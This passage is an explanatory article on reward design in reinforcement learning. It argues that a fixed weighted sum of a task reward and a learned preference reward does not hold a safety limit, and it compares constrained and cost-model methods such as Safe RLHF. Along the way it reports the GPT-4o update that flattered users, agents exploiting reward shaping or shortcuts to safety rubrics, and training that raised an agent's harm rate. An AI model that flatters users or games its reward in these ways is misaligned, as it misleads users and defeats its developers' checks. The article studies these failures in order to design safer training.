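# Why adding a learned preference reward to a task reward does not enforce safety, and when constrained or multi-objective methods do better

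## What is being added to what, and what would enforcing safety mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards. Engineers use this method to control robots and communication networks, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of these systems learn from two kinds of reward. One measures whether the system did its job. The other comes from a model of what people prefer, and developers often rely on it to discourage harm. The simplest way to use both is to add them. Whether such a sum can keep harm below a stated level is partly a mathematical question.

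### Reinforcement learning and the task reward

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the field's usual letters: s for a state or observation, a for an action, r for a reward and π for a policy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each available action a probability, so the same policy can behave differently on two runs of the same task. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode is the total of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

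return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. This average accounts for the different situations the agent may start in and for randomness in both the agent's choices and the environment.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode is often a single answer, with one reward at the end. When the model works as an agent with tools, the episode also includes all the commands it runs and their results.

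The task reward is the number an agent receives for doing its job. Where possible, developers have a deterministic program compute it by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer matches or software tests pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls such rewards verifiable. The program returns the same score every time at almost no expense. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much a model can improve with this kind of reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding only correct final answers and correct formatting, with equal weight. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the algorithm made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

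A task reward of this sort depends only on what the checker tests. If an agent deletes somebody's backups while making a test suite pass, the suite still passes and the reward is the same, so information about the harm has to come from another source.

### Preference models and the Bradley-Terry formula

No program exists to check most of what people care about in an answer, so developers collect comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt, y and z, and marks the better one. A second neural network, called a preference model, learns from many such judgements to score any answer. This score, written s(y) below, is the learned preference reward. Training a language model against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

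The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, state it in the form that language-model training uses:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(z))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. To fit the model, developers adjust the network to make the comparisons they collected as probable as possible. For each pair, this means lowering −log P(winner preferred to loser), which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

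In practice, the comparisons need not come from people. For its helpfulness model, DeepSeek used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs on which the averaged judgment was clear enough. A learned safety score also need not come from comparisons. DeepSeek trained its safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Such a model is closer to a cost model, which estimates a cost, a number for harm that developers keep separate from the task reward. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and had their annotators judge the two qualities separately.

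A learned score is also only an estimate, and training too hard against it can raise the score while making the answers worse. For this reason, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

### The penalty for drifting away

Most training of this kind includes a further term that holds the policy near its starting point. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL for short, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training,

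KL = average over π's answers of log( π(answer) / reference(answer) )

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model would rarely give. Training subtracts β times this divergence from the reward, where β is a small positive number. *AutoRule* (2025) adds a score for satisfying written rules to a preference-model score, then subtracts β times an approximate KL divergence.

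This term discourages strange behaviour, but it is not a safety device. How tightly it constrains the policy depends on β and on the reference. DeepSeek set β to 0.001. At that setting, a policy that typically gives its answers a thousand times the probability that the reference does incurs a penalty of about 0.007, which is small next to a reward of 1 for a right answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to its starting point. Even a policy that stays close to the reference is only about as safe as the reference itself. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on harmless-looking office requests, some of which concealed a hazard. Before any further training, the models avoided harm in only 8 to 21% of the episodes in which the hazard was present. A policy that stayed close to those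 models would still cause most of that harm.

### The sum and its twin

Write R for the task reward of an episode, S for its preference score and C for its cost. The additive objective tells the training algorithm to find the policy that maximises

average of (R + w × S)

where w is a fixed positive weight that the developer picks beforehand. Its twin puts harm in directly:

average of (R − w × C)

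The two objectives would be identical if the preference score were exactly the negative of the cost. In general they differ, because people comparing two answers respond to much besides harm. But both are weighted sums that combine two quantities into one number before training starts, so the algorithm receives only the total.

Published training recipes write the sum in several ways. *G3PO* (2026) includes a baseline that adds α times a verifiable reward to (1 − α) times a learned score for reasoning quality, with α set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Dividing by α does not change which policy is best, so these settings correspond to weights w of 4, 1 and 0.25 on the learned score. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) starts with a preference model trained only on helpfulness and adds a weighted sum of safety features, such as the probability that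 an answer contains a refusal or judgemental language. The sum has the same form, but here the preference score acts as the task reward and the added term represents safety.

The effect of the weights can be hard to predict from their ratio alone. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A second language model grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the average grade is multiplied by five to give a score of up to 25. A rule-based check gives either 0 or 25. The two scores are combined with weights of nine for the grade and one for the check. One extra point of average grade therefore adds 45 units, while passing the check adds 25, so a prediction that fails the check can outscore one that passes if its average grade is 0.6 points higher. This example concerns accuracy rather than harm, but a safety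 term weighted like the check could be outweighed in the same way.

Subtracting a safety penalty from the task reward is common in control engineering. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount whenever the system violates a state or input constraint, whatever the size of the violation, and combines this penalty with several other reward terms. One of those terms penalises ending an episode early, because an agent that expects further penalties could otherwise do better by ending it. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains language-model agents against a safety rubric, similarly subtracts 0.6 when the agent leaves its reasoning blank, which had been a possible shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. Dong and colleagues study safety penalties in tool-using agents whose reward function rewards finishing the task, slightly penalises each extra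 step and penalises harm.

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes the rewards used to train a model that handles images and text. Tasks with a known answer get verifiable rewards. Open-ended requests get a preference score plus "model-based penalty terms" meant to "enforce safety and reliability constraints". These terms discourage mixing languages and overconfident claims, and one rule sets the whole reward to zero when the answer contains an invented reference. The description gives no figure for how often any of these faults is allowed to occur. The verifiable rewards and the preference scores are also used in separate stages of training, 600 rounds of the first and then 300 of the second, on different prompts, so no single answer receives both.

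DeepSeek-R1 is a similar case, although its report writes the reward as a sum of a reasoning part, a general part and a part for keeping to one language. The reasoning part applies to prompts with checkable answers and the general part to the rest, and each general prompt gets either the helpfulness score or the safety score. If a share q of the prompts carries the preference score and the others carry the task reward, the average reward is still a weighted sum, (1 − q) × (average R) + q × (average S), which corresponds to w = q/(1 − q). The conflict is milder, because a passed test cannot offset harm in the same answer. It can arise only because one network serves all the prompts, so what it learns on one kind affects its behaviour on the other.

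*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a per-answer sum in a recent large-scale report. The Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat-Flash model on several task types in one run. On writing tasks, the method rescaled and added each answer's scores for preference, meeting written requirements, and length. When an answer met less than half of the weighted requirements, the team capped its preference score at the requirements score so that good style could not hide a failure. Developers do therefore add a task check and a preference score on the same answer, but large developers often combine the sum with separate stages, caps and vetoes. Arguments about the sum apply to those systems only to the extent that the sum determines the outcome.

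### Four things that "enforce" can mean

StepFun's word "enforce" can mean at least four things, and a method can enforce safety in one sense but not in another. The safety limit, d, is the largest cost the developer will accept.

**On average**, the policy's cost per episode must not exceed d. This is the usual meaning of "safety limit" in research on safe reinforcement learning, and the one used below unless otherwise noted. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. Constrained methods search for the feasible policy with the highest task reward, often using a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight on cost that is adjusted during training.

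**A limit on each episode** means that no episode the policy can produce may have a cost above d. Dai and colleagues begin with this kind of limit, requiring a cost of zero or less for every prompt and every answer. They then replace it with a limit on the average cost, because it is hard to guarantee the safety of every possible answer with reinforcement learning. A language model that samples its words at random gives at least a tiny probability to nearly any text, including harmful text, so a strict limit on every answer needs something outside the policy, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs or commands.

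A limit that holds **with high probability** allows the cost of an episode to exceed d, but only with probability δ or less. When C is 1 if harm happens and 0 if it does not, this is the same as a limit of δ on the average. The two limits differ when harm varies in size. For example, an agent that loses one file in every episode and an agent that loses a thousand files once in a thousand episodes both lose one file per episode on average. A rule that at least 99.99% of episodes must each lose no more than ten files accepts the first agent and rejects the second. "With high probability" sometimes refers instead to confidence in the training, as when a developer with limited data wants to be, say, 95% sure that the finished policy is feasible.

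Any of these limits can apply to the finished policy alone or to every intermediate policy during training as well. The distinction matters a great deal for a robot that learns on a factory floor or an agent that learns on live accounts, but hardly at all in a simulator, where nobody can be hurt. A developer also can't assume that harm will fall steadily during training. Dong and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common algorithm, on CAPE-Bench. This benchmark is a set of paired requests in which a hidden fact decides whether the requested action is a violation. Harm in the hazardous episodes rose from 31.2% before training to 86.3% after it, while the share of hazard-free tasks that the agent completed rose from 64.8% to 85.9%.

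The risk of harm also depends on how often the agent runs. If an agent does harm in one episode out of ten, independently each time, the probability that it does harm at least once in sixteen episodes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Dong and colleagues report both the rate for single episodes and the rate of harm in at least one of 16 runs of the same request. A user who cares about one irreversible accident will want the rate over repeated runs, though the single-episode rate may be enough for an insurer with thousands of such users.

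### Three policies

In a small invented example, a company has an agent that frees up space on a shared disk. The task reward measures how much of the job the agent gets done. Harm means deleting something a colleague still needed. The cost of an episode is 1 if this happens and 0 otherwise, so a policy's average cost equals its probability of harm. Three policies are available.

| Policy | Behaviour | Average task reward | Probability of harm |
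|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Asks before every deletion | 4 | 0 |
| Middling | Asks only about files that look important | 6 | 0.10 |
| Bold | Deletes without asking | 10 | 0.20 |

The company limits the average probability of harm to 0.10. Under a weighted sum with weight w, each policy's score is its task reward minus w times its probability of harm. The agent may also choose one of the three policies at random at the start of each episode, with fixed probabilities. Its task reward and probability of harm are then the averages of the chosen policies' figures, weighted by those probabilities. The agent's developers know the exact figures in the table, but developers training a real system can't count on that.

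## Why does a fixed weight fail to hold a safety limit?

Suppose the company with the disk-cleaning agent can measure harm perfectly, and its training algorithm always finds the policy with the highest score. The policy that maximizes a weighted sum can still exceed the limit of 0.10, and in this example no weight gives the highest score to the policy the company would want.

### A weight is a price

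With a weight of w on harm, Cautious scores 4, Middling scores 6 − 0.1w and Bold scores 10 − 0.2w.

| Weight on harm | Cautious | Middling | Bold | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 | Bold |
| 25 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 | Bold |
| 35 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | Cautious |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Cautious |

Bold scores higher than Cautious when 10 − 0.2w is more than 4, which is true at every weight below 30. Cautious scores highest above 30, and the two tie at exactly 30, which will matter for Lagrangian methods. Middling stays within the limit and earns more than Cautious, so it is the best single policy the company can allow. But it beats Cautious only at weights below 20 and Bold only at weights above 40, so no weight gives it the highest score.

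The weight works as a price. When training compares a safer policy with a riskier one, the riskier one scores higher whenever

(extra task reward) / (extra harm) > w

Moving from Cautious to Middling adds 2 units of task reward and 0.10 harm, or 20 units of reward per unit of harm. Moving from Middling to Bold adds 4 units of reward for the same added harm, or 40 per unit. Any weight low enough to favor Middling over Cautious therefore also favors Bold over Middling, so training selects Bold. If Middling earned 8 instead of 6, the two steps would add 40 and 20 units of reward per unit of harm, and any weight between 20 and 40 would select Middling. Whether a suitable weight exists therefore depends on how task reward grows with harm, which developers rarely know beforehand. The objective also doesn't include the limit, so if the company tightened it from 0.10 to 0.05, the trained agent would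 stay the same.

Putting a fixed weight on harm can still be reasonable. If each harm really loses the company as much value as 25 units of task reward, Bold is worth 5 and Cautious 4, so forbidding Bold loses value. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about cars, that trading one outcome people care about against another can raise the overall value if the weights are right. It also proposes money as the unit of a driving reward. But this argument requires measuring the task and the harm in a common unit of real value. A reward of 1 for passing a test suite has no such unit, and a company may have set a limit precisely because it could not agree on how much task reward would offset a harm.

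### The right price moves

Now suppose the company changes its task reward so that Bold earns 20 instead of 10, while the safety term and the other two policies' earnings stay the same. Bold now beats Cautious at every weight below 80. A developer who had chosen a weight of 40, above the old switch-over at 30, used to get an agent that did no harm. At that weight Bold now scores 12 and Cautious still scores 4, so the new agent deletes something a colleague needed in one episode out of five.

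Making the risky policy safer can have the same effect. If Bold's task reward returns to 10 and better file recognition cuts its probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.12, which is still over the limit, its score at a weight of 40 rises from 2 to 5.2. Training then switches from Cautious to Bold, and the trained agent's probability of harm rises from 0 to 0.12. The weight at which training switches is the gap in task reward divided by the gap in probability of harm, here 6/0.12 = 50. It therefore changes with anything that affects either gap, including the size of the task reward, the number of needed files on the disk and the agent's skill. A fixed weight can be enough if the developer knows in advance the most task reward the agent could ever gain per unit of harm, but the developer can't learn that for a new task from a weight that worked on an earlier one.

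Knox and colleagues examined how heavily researchers had penalized crashes in their reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the total reward in two hypothetical cases. In one, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total for crashing than for staying parked.

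A further test asked how safe a car must be before driving earns as much as staying parked. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the break-even point satisfies

reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

As an invented example, suppose staying parked earns 0, a successful trip earns 10 and a trip that ends in a crash earns −90. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has the same expected reward whether it drives or stays parked. To require 100,000 successful trips per crash, the designer would have to lower the total for a crashed trip to −1,000,000. Even under the strictest of the nine published reward functions, driving would be judged acceptable for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, so road standards apply only to the other eight.

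Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small. An unskilled agent that faces a very large penalty may correctly learn that its best option is not to drive, and then it gets no more practice. Knox and colleagues say the effective weight generally has to rise as the agent improves, and they suggest starting with a small weight and increasing it to its proper value. All eight teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the trial agents. If so, the weights were tuned for a less skilled agent than the final one.

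In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) trained simulated robots under a cost limit. Their algorithm has two adjustable numbers. One controls how much the policy explores, and it worked well at a fixed value. The other is the weight on cost, which they had to keep changing throughout training to hold the cost within its limit.

### Searching for a weight

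A developer who doesn't know the right weight can try several, but setting it too high can interfere with training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for large movements to standard simulated control tasks. At high weights, ordinary training often got stuck on policies that kept the penalty small and neglected the task. Training on the task reward alone first, and then on the full sum, gave a better balance under the same weights. In those cases the sum had a better solution that ordinary training missed, but the developer sees much the same useless agent as when the weight itself is wrong. For a mobile robot that had to avoid obstacles, Freitag and colleagues left out the collision penalty because in their tests it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy.

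The search gets much harder when there are several requirements, each with its own weight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a game-like arena, in work connected with Ubisoft, the video-game company. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, plus small rewards for getting closer. It also had to meet up to three other requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward function subtracted a fixed penalty for every step on which it broke one of these rules. Roy and colleagues tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For every combination, they trained an agent for three million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

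When the marker requirement was the only one, all seven agents met it, and those with penalties from 0.1 to 2 also navigated well. After the lava requirement was added, only two of the 49 penalty combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. One used penalties of 0.1 and 2, the other 0.25 and 1. The lava interfered with the task much more than the marker did, so most settings produced an agent that either broke the rule or navigated poorly. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

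Finding no suitable weights on the grid doesn't prove that none exist. They could lie between the values tested or need longer training, and the experiment trained only one agent per combination, in a single arena. It does show how quickly the number of training runs grows as requirements are added. Testing seven values for each of five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

Roy and colleagues then specified the limits directly and let the algorithm adjust the weights during training. With five requirements, the agent met them all but failed at the task. It succeeded once they also required it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. These runs lasted ten million steps, over three times as long as the grid-search runs, so the results are not directly comparable. They still show that stating limits can replace the grid search, although the first set of limits was not sufficient. Dai and colleagues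 later tried seven fixed weights on a language model.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues at Sony (2025) had a similar difficulty in *Constraints as Rewards*, where they trained a six-legged, wheeled robot to stand up. They wrote five reward functions by hand, each combining a term for the robot's pose with a penalty of 1 for falling. None of the five got the simulated robot into the target position, while training on constraints alone did. They explicitly do not claim that every reward function would fail. The constraints also included requirements that the rewards lacked, such as keeping the robot's body off the floor, so the weights were not the only difference.

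### When a new reward joins the sum

A weight that holds a safety limit can stop doing so when developers add another reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

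OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The update it examines added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also changed how memory and newer data were handled. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably made the shift worse, since they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

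An invented example shows how training can start to encourage flattery even if nobody lowers a weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 points higher on everything else. Its total is 0.5 lower, so training discourages flattery. If a new signal then gives the flattering answer an extra 0.7 points, its total becomes 0.2 higher, and training encourages flattery. Adding that signal would not have changed a separate limit on sycophancy.

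Enforcing that limit would have required measuring sycophancy, however, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it. Its other automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The account gives no weights or formula, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure came from the balance of signals and how much from the other changes.

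### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Researchers also add rewards to help an agent learn faster, which they call reward shaping. Ideally, the added reward gives hints along the way without changing which policy is best, but a badly designed one can produce odd behaviour. In a lecture on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching its goal. A designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Moving forward now gains 2 points and moving back loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point, and repeating it forever earns more than reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

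The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, without discounting, a potential that rises by 3 with each forward move adds 3 for going forward and subtracts 3 for going back. A round trip then gains nothing from the shaping. The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. The discounted extra rewards are

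(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If Φ is zero once the episode is over, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

This guarantee is a problem for safety. Suppose the disk company gives a potential of −5 to every state in which the agent has deleted a needed file. The agent loses points when it deletes the file, but it gets them back when the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode. Bold, the best policy under the task reward alone, therefore remains the best. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the return that each action will bring. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization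 are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as starting those estimates at different values, which leaves the agent's goal unchanged.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that an added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work to all changes that preserve the best policies in each particular task. In the disk example, subtracting 20 times the harm is not potential-based, but Bold remains the best policy because the weight is below 30. A safety term is useful only if it changes the best policy, and which policy becomes best still depends on the same trade-off rates between task reward and harm.

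The change may also be unwelcome. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, often to encourage habits that sound safe. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight papers with shaping that they studied in detail discussed any guarantee that the shaping left the best policy unchanged.

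### Human feedback as a hint

Learned human feedback can also serve as a hint, and in one study adding it to the reward was not the best way to use it. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) had people watch an agent and give it positive or negative signals, then trained a model to predict those signals. They compared eight ways of combining the model with a task reward in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent lost 1 point for every step. One method added the predicted feedback to the reward. Another, which they later named action biasing, left the reward unchanged and added the prediction to the agent's estimates only when it chose an action.

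Adding feedback to the reward helped the agent, but action biasing gave the most reward over the 500 episodes of training and roughly tied for the best final performance. A potential-based version had the least influence of the eight methods. Knox and Stone (2012) retested four of the methods over a range of weights in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, and included a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. On that task, adding feedback to the reward made no significant difference even at the best weight they tried. Action biasing worked well on both tasks, as did letting the feedback model choose some of the actions. In general, methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action, and worse the more they altered what the agent learned from its experience.

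These experiments measured speed and skill on two small tasks, not harm. Their human feedback also favoured the same goal as the task reward, whereas a safety signal matters most when it conflicts with the task reward. Knox and Stone defined the best behaviour by the task reward alone, and most of their methods deliberately phased out the human feedback. In the 2010 experiments, the weight on the added feedback shrank by 2% after every episode, so after 100 episodes it was about 13% of its starting value. This schedule suits feedback that the agent no longer needs once it has learned the task. If the feedback were the only thing stopping the agent from deleting a colleague's files, the same schedule would steadily reduce the penalty for deleting them.

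## What do human comparisons fail to say about safety?

So far the disk company has known exactly how often each policy causes harm. A developer who relies on human feedback has to estimate that rate, usually from people's choices between two answers. These choices are easy to collect, but they don't show where safe behaviour begins or how bad each harm is.

### A score without a zero

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Suppose a preference model gives three answers to a question about cleaning products the scores 2, 0 and −1. A model that scores them 102, 100 and 99 predicts the same choices. More data does not settle which scores are right, because *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores approach the true ones only up to an added constant. *From Approximation to Emergence*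 (2026) points out that this constant can also differ between prompts, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on a medical question therefore may not mean the same thing as a score of 3 on a cooking question.

People can rank three harmless answers in the same way as three dangerous ones, so the comparisons don't show whether any of the answers are safe. A score of 2 may belong to the least bad of several dangerous answers, and no threshold on the score means "safe enough". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to add a separate calibration step before they use such a score to block unsafe answers. This step requires a different kind of information, such as judgements of single answers.

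Human comparisons don't fix the zero point of a learned score. When each episode is one answer, this doesn't change which policy maximizes a weighted sum. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so adding 100 to every answer's score for a prompt raises all policies' totals equally. But a safety limit depends on the zero point. If the developer requires an average cost of at most 5, adding 100 to every cost makes a feasible policy infeasible.

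Some training recipes fix the zero point of the scores, but they don't tie it to safety. In the last two of their three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of each score. This pulls the scores towards zero, so a helpfulness score of zero roughly marks an average answer in the training data, which is a bad answer if most of the answers there are bad.

Adding a learned reward to a task reward also causes problems when the reward model scores every step of an episode and those scores are summed. Suppose annotators compare clips of 50 steps each. Adding a constant b to every step raises both clips' totals by 50b, so the comparisons give no information about b. Whole episodes differ in length, however, and an episode of T steps gains bT, which rewards or penalizes length even though no annotator asked for that. If b = 0.1, an agent that takes 60 steps to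 do a job earns 4 points more than one that does the same job in 20. If b = −0.1, it earns 4 points less, and an agent may learn to skip parts of the job or quit early. Developers can avoid this by making every episode equally long, or by including clips of different lengths in the comparisons.

### What the size of a gap measures

Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the gap that a level of agreement implies:

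s(y) − s(z) = log( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the share of people who prefer y. If 99% prefer y, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6. If 99.9% do, it is log 999, or about 6.9. The reason for their preference does not enter the formula. Some invented figures show what follows.

| Fault in the worse answer | Share preferring the better answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 99.9% | 6.9 |
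| Tells the user to mix bleach and ammonia | 99% | 4.6 |
| Gives ten times the correct dose of a drug | 70% | 0.8 |

Annotators reliably notice an insult, but many would miss a wrong dose. Training on these scores therefore gives avoiding one insult about the same weight as avoiding eight overdoses. If annotators unanimously preferred one response to another, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be infinite, and the gap actually learned would depend only on the details of training.

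Without further assumptions, comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. One defence of comparisons is that people choose less consistently when less is at stake, so agreement should roughly follow importance. That would work if the random error in people's judgements were the same size everywhere, measured in real value, but *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. People judge what they attend to, and they also have habits, such as liking familiar formats or concise answers. A Bradley-Terry model can fit such a habit perfectly and include it in the learned reward. Where the habit is stronger than the difference people noticed, it reverses the ranking.

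People's comparisons may not fit any set of scores. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry formula puts each pair about 1 point apart. A is then about 2 points above C, so about 88% should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three figures. Training still produces scores as a compromise, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that this compromise can reverse the ranking people would reach on careful reflection.

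*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves a related result, that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can reliably find the model people would most prefer. Whitfill's example is a choice between fixing a factual error on one prompt and improving the style on another. Everyone may prefer the improved answer on each prompt, but those preferences don't show which improvement matters more. Whitfill collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better answer. Adding them to preference training helped models concentrate on the improvements that mattered most, and on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard these models beat those trained only on comparisons. The benchmarks measure quality rather than harm, but payment judgements could at least show how much worse people consider an overdose than an insult.

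### Two questions in one label

Many comparisons ask annotators which answer is better overall. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, and the other refuses and explains the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so an annotator has to decide how much helpfulness offsets how much harm. Each annotator uses their own value of the weight w. If they split evenly, the fitted reward gap between the two answers is zero, as it would be for two equally good answers to a harmless question.

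Dai and colleagues had annotators relabel the answers from their first round with a single overall preference. The annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels themselves and approved fewer than 80% of the overall preferences, compared with at least 90% of the separate judgments.

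Separate questions do not guarantee better agreement, though. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger dataset from the same group at Peking University, in which annotators agreed 62.39% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless. These rates are about the same as for the single question in the other experiment. Because the two datasets differ, the gap between them cannot be attributed to the wording. Some annotators also struggled to separate the two qualities, and Dai and colleagues wrote guides to help them.

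The annotators in *BeaverTails* agreed much more often when they marked single answers as safe or unsafe than when they compared answers. They agreed on 81.68% of these labels. About 45% of the answers were safe, so random labelling in those proportions would have produced agreement of only about 51%. Labelling single answers may be easier, since many are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, while comparisons often involve two similar answers. But it is also the judgement needed to apply a safety limit.

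### Putting a zero back

The cost model in Safe RLHF uses both kinds of judgement. Annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to each prompt by harmlessness. For a pair in which y is the more harmful answer and z the less harmful one, the cost model C is trained to lower

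−log σ(C(y) − C(z)) − log σ(±C(y)) − log σ(±C(z))

where σ is the logistic function, and the sign is plus for an answer labelled unsafe and minus for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with higher scores now meaning more harm. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues explain the label terms by imagining an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling a real answer unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, which happens with probability σ(C), where C is the real answer's cost. An answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labeled unsafe, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance. The labels therefore set the zero point that comparisons between real answers leave undefined, and it is the same for every prompt.

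The model sometimes places answers on the wrong side of that zero. In the first round, it put 95.62% of test answers on the correct side. The figure was about 85% in the second and third rounds, after the researchers had begun adding prompts designed to defeat the model. A final cost model trained on data from all three rounds reached 85.83%, so about one answer in seven fell on the wrong side.

The cost is still in the same unit, so 4.6 means that 99% of annotators would call an answer unsafe, whether it is mildly offensive or lethal. Averaging the costs also lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. In the last two rounds, the limit on average cost was −3. A policy meets this limit if every answer costs −3, which means a risk of about 5% per answer. It also meets the limit if 70% of its answers cost −6 and the other 30% cost +4, although almost a third of its answers are then probably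 harmful. A cost of 0 for safe answers and 1 for unsafe ones, like the disk company's, would prevent this offsetting.

### Can comparisons outvote the labels?

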